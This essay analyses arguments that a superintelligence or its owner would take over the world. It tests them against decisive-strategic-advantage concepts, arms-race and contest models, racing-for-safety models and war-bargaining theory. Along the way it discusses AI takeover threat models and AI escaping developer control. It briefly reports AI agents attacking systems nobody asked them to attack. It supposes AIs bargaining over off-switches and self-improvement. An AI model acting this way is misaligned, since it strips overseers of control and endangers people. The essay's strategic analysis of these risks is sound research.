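# Capability Gaps, Arms Races and Threats: Arguments That a Superintelligence Would Simply Win, and the Path They Leave Out

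## The argument and its missing steps

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Many people who write about AI predict that such a system, or whoever owned it, would take over the world. In everyday versions of the argument, people say a superintelligence would "just" talk its way past its guards, or "just" invent something its opponents couldn't counter. The word "just" replaces an explanation of how a very intelligent system would gain power.

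Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, gave a serious version in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. By a takeover, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing goals would call the shots on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, that a year from now there may be systems much better than humans at almost everything, and that humans would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them. The first half of that statement is about ability and the second is about a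 contest. Something has to connect the two. (Christiano does go on to describe a concrete scenario; many people who use the short form do not.)

Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. A very large capability gap will open, either between an AI and humanity or between the owner of an AI and everyone else.
2. The AI, or its owner, wants something that others oppose.
3. A party that is sufficiently more capable than its opponents gets what it wants.
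4. So the AI, or its owner, wins.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Forecasters work on whether the capability gap will open, and alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, work on whether an AI would want something people oppose. But the argument depends most on premise 3, the claim that the more capable party gets its way. A brilliant strategist locked in a cell may be far more capable than her guards and want to leave against their wishes. Whether she gets out depends on the door, the guards' orders, what she can offer them and how long she has. Perhaps a good enough strategist always gets out, but someone would have to show that, and it would depend on cells and guards as much as on strategists.

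The word "sufficiently" is also ambiguous. If it means "capable enough to win", then premise 3 is true by definition, and whoever makes the argument must show that a gap of that size is coming. If it means an amount that could be measured before the contest, such as a score on reasoning tests or the speed of research, then the premise is an empirical claim about conflict and could turn out false. An argument that switches between these meanings looks stronger than it is. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series on possible routes to world domination, states that much thinking about AI policy presupposes that an actor with sufficiently more advanced AI could disempower any opponent.

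### Capability, power and decisive strategic advantage

General capability is how well a system performs across many kinds of cognitive task. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world against opposition, and it needs access, resources and time as well as capability. A very capable system can therefore have little power. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that all the copies of an AI together could be worth more than the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still give no one a commanding position, because different parties might control different copies. She adds that new technologies usually end up this way.

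The word "superintelligence" has acquired a second meaning. In September 2026 the White House issued an executive order that rebranded AI across US federal agencies as "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). That usage includes programs that summarise email, which would not count as superintelligence in the older sense that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

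The ideas behind the argument are older than Bostrom's work. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" could leave humans far behind. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s as the Singularity, the point after which self-improving machines would upend everything people know.

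In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". He asked whether a single AI project might gain one and use it to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Because the definition refers to the outcome, saying that a project has this advantage already grants that it could win. The disputed step is the earlier inference from a capability gap to the advantage. Grace, summarizing the chapter, writes that a project will get a decisive strategic advantage if the gap between its capability and that of other projects is big enough.

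Later writers have tightened the concept. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage depends on an agent's situation, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished along with it would not have dominated anyone. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes willingness in the definition, which Bostrom had kept separate from ability. It requires an actor to have both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, while continuing to develop its own. The same weapon may therefore be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy that would never use it.

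The size of the gap depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff, as the same essay uses the term, lasts hours to weeks, and a slow one lasts months to years. The speed matters because the same lead in time can produce very different leads in capability. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve and the second runs three months behind the first. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.2. If it doubles every week, the factor is 2^13, or about 8,000. This calculation doesn't show how much of an advantage a factor of 8,000 would give in a conflict.

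Christiano took up that matter in 2014, in a dissent that Grace published alongside her summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread before a small group can gain a decisive advantage from them, because the group either sells the technology or falls behind a larger world that keeps doing research. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He added in the comments that with a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a large enough jump was conceivable but unlikely. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. His 2026 warnings concern this kind of rapid change, so he seems to have revised his estimate of how fast change will happen more than his view of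 its effects.

### Two contests that share one argument

The "either ... or" in Premise 1 joins two different conflicts, one in which an AI acts against humanity and one in which a state or company uses a superior AI against its rivals. People often raise both together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and also discusses how developers might lose control of a model. Both worries may be justified, but they need different arguments.

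A state enters its contest with territory, an army, tax revenue and officials who follow orders, but its rivals have these too, and some have nuclear weapons. An AI that turned against its developers would begin with only the access they had given it, and would have to get the rest from people by trade, deceit or force. An owner who relies on an AI to win also needs it to obey, whereas the AI can win only if it is able to stop obeying. Any evidence that very capable systems escape human control therefore makes a takeover by AI more likely and lasting rule by an AI's owner less likely.

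A company is an awkward case between the two, because it has money and data centres but keeps them in a country with police and courts. Christiano commented on Grace's post that an economically dominant firm seems much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

The contest between states has already shaped policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because it believed that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people) would gain irreversible dominance. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026)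 he asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics are left out of the account. He connects the two contests by asking why, if AI becomes powerful enough to override those factors, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI arrives.

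In December 2026 governments and companies are making decisions based on these arguments. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and cites an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems (summarised in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Christiano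 told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year is nearer 10% than 1%, and that superintelligence within a year has perhaps a one-in-three chance on the current trajectory. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations allows that superintelligence could come in three to five years if present scaling trends hold, but cautions that it "is not a given".

### Five links, and how the atomic bomb passed through them

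A path is the sequence of steps from today's systems to the outcome that an argument predicts. To compare arguments it helps to cut every path into the same pieces. The five links below are a yardstick made for that purpose, not a standard classification:

1. Gaining the capability.
2. Gaining access and resources.
3. Turning these into physical, economic or military means.
4. Surviving detection and response.
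5. Holding the result.

The steps need not happen in strict order. Opponents can detect and respond at any point, and a party may need some resources before it can gain the capability at all. An argument without a path infers the outcome from the size of the capability gap and leaves one or more steps unstated. Readers cannot check an unstated step, though its omission is not evidence against it.

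*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* has a similar list of six questions about any proposed route to domination: how plausible it is, how mature the technology is, which actors could use it, what materials it needs, how long the actor must control the AI, and what could counter it. Most of these fall under resources, means or response. The essay covers whether the winner stays on top in its definition of decisive strategic advantage, which requires that rivals stop developing.

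The atomic bomb is a useful test of these links, because the principle became public years before anyone had a weapon. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, drawing on what physicists then knew about the energy in radium. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Within months, physicists in several countries realized that a chain reaction might release enormous energy. At that point, German physicists arguably knew as much about the relevant science as anyone.

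Knowing about fission did not give physicists uranium, money or authority. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, asking President Roosevelt for the government's attention. Serious resources came only when the United States committed to the Manhattan Project in 1942. The project cost about two billion dollars and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the explosive material, and only a small share went to the laboratory that designed the bombs. The first test took place in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission in Berlin.

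To deliver an atomic bomb, the Americans needed specially modified long-range bombers and an airfield within reach of Japan, as well as a device that worked on a test tower. They had the airfield because US forces had captured the island of Tinian the previous summer, in a campaign that did not depend on the physicists' work.

Countries differed in how well they could detect and disrupt rival nuclear programmes. Germany and Japan had no means of attacking the American plants. But Norwegian commandos sabotaged the factory in Norway that supplied the German project with heavy water, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Soviet Union was America's ally and had spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

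The United States then had to keep its monopoly, but in 1947 its stockpile was only about a dozen bombs. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once. One thought it could. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace commented that even if the country might have managed it, a small group within the country would have found it hard. The United States also proposed a plan for international control of atomic energy. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the American side could outvote his. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, but it took several more years to build up the means of delivering one to American cities.

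RAND researchers have framed the same problem for AGI in economic terms, asking when feedback through the economy turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on a rival's ability to compete. The American lead in nuclear weapons was temporary, and some senior American officers wanted a preventive war while it lasted. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that Dwight Eisenhower recoiled at the expected number of dead, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." It is hard to tell how far the United States was unable to exploit its lead and how far it was unwilling, and the difference matters for the comparison with AI. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom thinks that many of the scruples and fears that keep people from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. A machine might, for example, stake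 everything it has on an even chance of doubling it, a bet that people hesitate to take.

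## Arms-race models and what a large lead does to them

People who expect states to compete for superintelligence usually call the competition an arms race. In an arms race, two or more parties each raise their effort in response to the others'. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, passes on the warning that an arms race, unlike a footrace, has no finish line. Those who urge a race to superintelligence think this one does have a finish line, because they expect whoever arrives first to win everything. The size of the lead is therefore very important, and the two standard models of arms races predict opposite effects from a large one.

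### Richardson's equations

The older model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x is one country's level of arms and y is the other's, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries add to their arms. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arsenal. Richardson called a and b "fatigue" because the cost of a country's existing arms slows its buildup. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

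Arms levels are in balance when both rates are zero, and the countries return to that balance after a disturbance only if ab > kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. Suppose k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and g and h are 3. Both countries then settle at 3 units of arms. If a and b fall to 0.5, every increase provokes a larger one and both arsenals grow exponentially.

Richardson compared the equations with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But as Smith points out, spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons. Most surveys of later work find limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then broke down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

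The model gives strange results when the two sides are very unequal. If one country in the stable example has 300 units of arms and the other has 3, the weak country starts to arm at 297 units a year, about a hundred times its whole arsenal. The strong one starts to disarm at 594 units a year, because its arms are expensive and its rival barely provokes it. The model has no budget limits and no way for either country to win or give up. Richardson acknowledged this, writing that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

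Smith also reports an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails for technologies with increasing returns, where each advance makes the next one easier. With these technologies, the dominant party becomes more dominant, and the others have reason to switch to other means of fighting, such as terrorism. An AI that helps to build its successors would be such a technology.

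### A contest for a prize

Economists have a different model, in which both sides do stop to think. It uses a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the effort it spends and how effective that effort is. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V to each of them. The stronger side spends x and the weaker side spends y, and each unit of the stronger side's effort counts r times as much. The simplest formula is

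stronger side's chance of winning = rx / (rx + y)

Each side wants to maximise its chance of winning times V, minus what it spends, so it raises its spending until one more unit would add only one unit to its expected winnings. For the stronger side this happens when V·ry/(rx + y)² = 1, and for the weaker side when V·rx/(rx + y)² = 1. Both equations can hold only if the two sides spend the same amount (x = y). Substituting this into either equation gives spending of V·r/(1 + r)² each, and the stronger side wins with probability r/(1 + r). *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* (Häfner and Nöldeke, 2016) solves a more general version, of which this is the simplest case.

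| Effectiveness ratio r | Each side spends | Stronger side wins | Weaker side's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% | 0.25V |
| 10 | 0.083V | 91% | 0.0083V |
| 100 | 0.0098V | 99% | 0.0001V |

In this model, a very large gap ends the race instead of intensifying it. Two equal sides together use up resources worth half the prize fighting over it. When one side is a hundred times as effective as the other, that total falls to about 2%. The weaker side hardly tries because trying gains it so little, and the stronger side hardly needs to.

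Some of that result comes from the choice of formula. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that standard contests of this sort are built so that extra effort by the leader makes the trailing side's effort less productive. They study contests in which the leader's effort can instead make the trailing side's effort more productive. AI may be partly like that, since a laboratory that publishes its methods, or fails to keep them secret, helps the laboratories behind it.

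Under the formula, neither side ever quits completely either, because the smallest effort wins everything against an opponent who spends nothing. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic, since countries do sometimes surrender, and proposed a formula based on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing but still keeps about 7% of the prize, because a victor can rarely find and seize everything. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit open battlefields with good information, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who get tired.

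He also showed that an older theory of combat, by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, is the extreme case of the ratio formula, in which the slightest edge decides the outcome. In Lanchester's equations, the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins. Of these models, Lanchester's comes closest to the premise that a sufficiently more capable party gets what it wants, but even there the result depends on the size of each side's force as well as its effectiveness.

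### Where r comes from

The number r is effectiveness in one particular contest, and nothing in the model derives it from general capability. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, describe three ways economists represent a stronger competitor: they multiply its effort, raise its effort to a higher power or lower its costs. In each case, they choose the number themselves. Häfner and Nöldeke prove that suitable numbers can produce almost any division of the prize, provided the fight wastes some of it. Someone who sets r at 100 because an AI is "a hundred times smarter" is therefore assuming the outcome.

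The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose an AI does half the work of a military campaign a hundred times as fast as people, and the other half, such as moving fuel or pouring concrete, no faster. If the two halves must happen one after the other, the whole campaign goes only about twice as fast. With r = 2, the stronger side wins 67% of the time and each side spends 0.22V, almost as much as two equals would. But an AI that found a way to win without the slow half could have a very large r, and the model can't be used to judge which case is more likely.

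The prize may also be worth more to one side than to the other. If the weaker side values it a hundred times as much, perhaps because losing means destruction, it will spend a hundred times as much, provided it has the resources. That gives it an even chance against an opponent whose spending is a hundred times as effective. This helps explain some cases in which a much stronger side failed. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being far more powerful than any of its opponents. When the Taliban returned to power in 2021, the American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's.

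Mateusz's most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off everyone who tried to establish contact. He concedes that outsiders had little to gain there. I would put more weight on Afghanistan, where the stronger side did want something and spent twenty years trying to get it, though there were limits to what it would sacrifice and how many people it would kill.

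### Trading safety for speed

In a race to build AI, the effort that matters may be whatever the builders are willing to give up to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams give up safety. Each team has a capability c, which here means its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

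The teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and a number µ. When µ is high, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, and skimping on safety gains little by comparison. In every version of the model, the risk of disaster falls as µ rises. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, the paper's formula gives a 67% risk of disaster when µ is 1, 42% when µ is 2 and about 10% when µ is 10. Once the lead exceeds 1, the second team couldn't catch up even by abandoning every precaution, so the leader has no reason to reduce its own safety.

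Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk in this model. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two bitter rivals with µ = 1 face a 50% risk instead of 67%, because neither can see that the other is close behind. Adding a third team that is equally uninformed brings the risk back up to 67%.

These results match the contest model, in which competition is fiercest between near equals. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI wins the prize, so their model cannot support the claim that it would win. They also assume that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slower. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a long lead gives a team time to look for a method but doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

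### Why winning might not help the winner

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from two premises that a government needs to have a reason to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow from these premises, without defending them.

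If rival states understand what is coming, they may attack the project or steal from it before it is finished. A state that finishes owns a system that can defeat any army, and losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing the race. Control would also be especially hard to achieve. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even if control holds, the few people who command the system have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters as over foreign armies.

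Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine.

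Much of the argument depends on the numbers chosen, though. A government that is confident of controlling a superintelligence might value winning alone at 20 instead of 2, and it would then race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds. They propose an agreement that each side can verify, which would reduce the 20% chance.

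Mateusz considers what happens if the first premise is false and no AI within reach would be decisive. The two sides might then race into something like the nuclear stand-off, with more dangerous weapons and no winner. Mateusz adds that people who recommend racing rarely explain how the winner would use a lead that fell short of total dominance.

### Whether a small lead can grow

So far the size of the lead has been a given. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND report on when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one, models how it changes. There are two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them: q for the quality of their AI, u for how widely they use it, and h for their hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so that zero means parity. In slightly simplified notation,

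dq/dt = φ + λ₁q + β·min(u, h)

du/dt = ξ + ρq + λ₂u − τ·max(u − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + γw + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent a head start that fades after 3 to 24 months. Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. It is negative if the follower catches up by imitation and positive if having a lead helps the leader extend it. The leader learns from using its AI (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). The last equation includes the income gap, w, because a richer economy can buy more hardware (γ). The term with τ slows the leader's deployment when deployment exceeds what the available hardware can support.

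When there is plenty of hardware and the head start is over, the gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ. The second condition has the same form as Richardson's ab > kl, but the two quantities feeding each other are parts of one side's lead instead of two arsenals. A lead can therefore grow even if the follower is good at imitation. Suppose the quality and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20% a year on their own, so that λ₁λ₂ is about 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the lead grows. When hardware is scarce, a leader can also extend its lead by spending its extra income on more hardware.

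Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The gaps closed in about 20% of them, and in about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Of those extreme cases, 96% had an intelligence explosion, meaning a positive λ₁. Once the leader was five times as rich as the follower, even a strong effort to deny the leader technology and hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of cases without one.

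These percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not forecasts. The simulations drew λ₁ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so the lead was self-reinforcing from the start in five-eighths of them. The upper limit rests on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's gain from automated research stays out of the follower's reach. Sytsma also says that economic dominance doesn't imply the ability to coerce anyone, and the model leaves out loss of control and the formation of alliances.

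In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019), who now directs the AI Futures Project, tried to show that a small lead could become decisive without an intelligence explosion. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He compared military powers by Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time (r = 10 in the table above). He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.

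If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. Technology companies often have leads of that length. Britain had failed to keep its industrial inventions at home, but Kokotajlo expected a single AI project to leak much less than a whole economy. The leader could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, and so extend its lead without doing more research than the rest of the world. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to take over.

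Some months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in the essay that its critics had missed, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). The essay had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public research pushes every project, the gap in seconds shrinks.

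Suppose the leading project knows 1,100 ideas and its rival knows 1,000 and gains 100 a year, so the leader is a year ahead. Later, progress is ten times faster. The leader knows 10,150 ideas, and the rival knows 10,000 and gains 1,000 a year. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 150 but shrunk from a year to about eight weeks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of such faster progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

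A reader asked whether the lead in ideas might decide conflicts, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. By Hirshleifer's distinction, the leader's advantage in the example grows if it depends on the difference in ideas but falls from 10% to 1.5% if it depends on the ratio. Kokotajlo made an exception for a takeoff lasting several years, where a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. The argument for a runaway leader therefore depends heavily on how much of the world's progress happens inside one organisation and stays there.

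### When "race" is the right word

In the contest model, spending peaks when the two sides are equally effective (r = 1), and in *Racing to the Precipice* the leader cuts the most corners when its lead is smallest. "Race" therefore describes the period before a large gap opens, and the racers are the companies and states building AI, since the AI itself does not yet exist. If an AI became a hundred times as effective as humanity in a conflict, the contest model would predict very little fighting, and the weaker side would do better to consider what it could still offer or threaten. A state that expects to fall hopelessly behind has its strongest reason to act before that happens, while its effort can still affect the outcome.

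It is harder to say how much the builders should know about one another during this period. In 2026 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, the plan has the United States and China be extremely open about their AI research to prevent a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such openness would usually raise the risk, because each team would see how close its rivals were. But that model assumes the teams cannot make agreements. In a trust dilemma, where agreements are possible, a government that can see its rival holding back has a reason to hold back too.

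## Threats and bargains between humans and a far more capable AI

A party too weak to win a fight may still have something to offer its opponent, or some way of hurting it. People's ability to bargain with or threaten a superintelligence depends on whether it would still care what they chose to do.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. A country uses brute force when it is strong enough to take what it wants and keep what it has, whatever its enemy would prefer. It uses coercion when it hurts its enemy, or threatens to, to persuade the enemy to give in. The hurting gains the country nothing directly, and coercion works best when the violence is held in reserve.

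A threat here is a credible, conditional promise of harm, meant to change somebody's choice. The victim must know what the other side wants, and must believe that refusing will bring harm and complying won't. Someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. Carrying out the threat might also hurt the party making it, but as Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, that need not matter much if the other side believes the threat. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of another of his books, points out that nobody has to carry out a threat that works, whereas a promise that works has to be kept.

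A party that can take what it wants doesn't need to threaten. Deterrence requires the ability to hurt an opponent, and a much weaker side sometimes has that ability. Schelling noted that two sides may each be able to hurt the other, even though two armies can't both overpower each other. In the late 1940s, Jewish fighters in Palestine could not expel the British by force, but they could cause enough fear and frustration to influence British decisions.

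Schelling also notes that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". In his example, police take a man to jail using a hold that hurts unless he walks, so he walks. An AI that needed people to run power stations would have to pay, persuade or coerce them. An AI with enough robots of its own would not need their consent, so an AI's need to bargain depends on the machinery it controls as well as its intelligence.

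### What peace is worth to each side

The standard model of bargaining under the threat of war comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon tried to explain why wars happen at all, since war is destructive and two rational sides should prefer to agree on a division in advance.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. A therefore expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. These are their disagreement points, meaning what each ends up with if bargaining fails. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between

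p − c_A and p + c_B

If A has a 60% chance of winning a war and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting, any split that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both than war.

| A's chance of winning | Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Most that A would cede | Least that B would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0 |
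| 99.9% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

The last row represents the kind of contest people imagine between humanity and a superintelligence. In the model, there are still bargains that both sides prefer to war. But A would cede at most 0.0011, and peace saves it only 0.0001, which almost any inconvenience in dealing with B would outweigh.

The middle row shows that A's near-certainty of winning is only part of the reason. If A's losses from the war would be 0.1, it would still give up about a tenth of the prize to avoid fighting, even though it would almost certainly win. People who argue that a superintelligence would be sure to win have therefore said little about the terms it would accept. They also have to show that it would lose little by fighting.

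Fearon measured the costs of war relative to what the sides stand to gain. Two states with little to gain from each other therefore have high costs, even if a war would do little damage. Losing some data centres might matter little to an AI that wanted all the matter and energy on Earth, but even a small war would not be worth fighting for an AI that wanted hardly anything people own.

Even a tiny share could be worth a lot. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, 0.0011 of it would be slightly more than today's entire economy. People would still need some assurance that the AI wouldn't take that share back later.

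In Fearon's account, rational states fight mainly for two reasons. One is that each knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Suppose two sides are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think their chances are even, each expects $30 from war, and both would prefer many possible splits to fighting. If each is certain that it would win, each demands at least $80, and no split satisfies both. The other reason is a commitment problem, where both sides prefer some bargain to war but at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

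### AI of roughly human power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong in a conflict between such AIs and humans.

Information failures are the first obstacle to a bargain, because the two sides would find it hard to agree on who would win. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, which is also why r in a contest success function is a guess. Humans and AIs have no past war with each other to learn from, and they might analyse the same evidence differently. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. Those people would put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

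His second cause is a shift in power. Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner keeps both prizes, and war damage takes 0.1 from each side. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year. By fighting now, people can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, the AI could give them all of this year's prize, but next year it will accept no less than the 0.8 it could expect from fighting, which leaves them 0.2. Waiting therefore gives people at most 1.2, so they attack.

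Both sides would have done better with a bargain that gave people 1.4 and the AI 0.6 over the two years, but the AI can't credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war through several commitment problems of this kind. Goldstein expects AI to cause such shifts because its abilities grow with computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AIs may improve themselves. Some bargains would also shift power, since any concession over an off-switch or the AI's right to improve itself would change each side's strength in the next negotiation.

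The third cause would make a war more likely to escalate. Enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement by stopping at what Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous limits such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits work best when both sides have something comparable to protect. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own that humans could spare in return for human ones, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

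In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back by limiting the war, and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. He suggests creating a focal point by giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict might stop at its border. He also proposes better measurements of what AIs can do and a cap on how fast their abilities grow.

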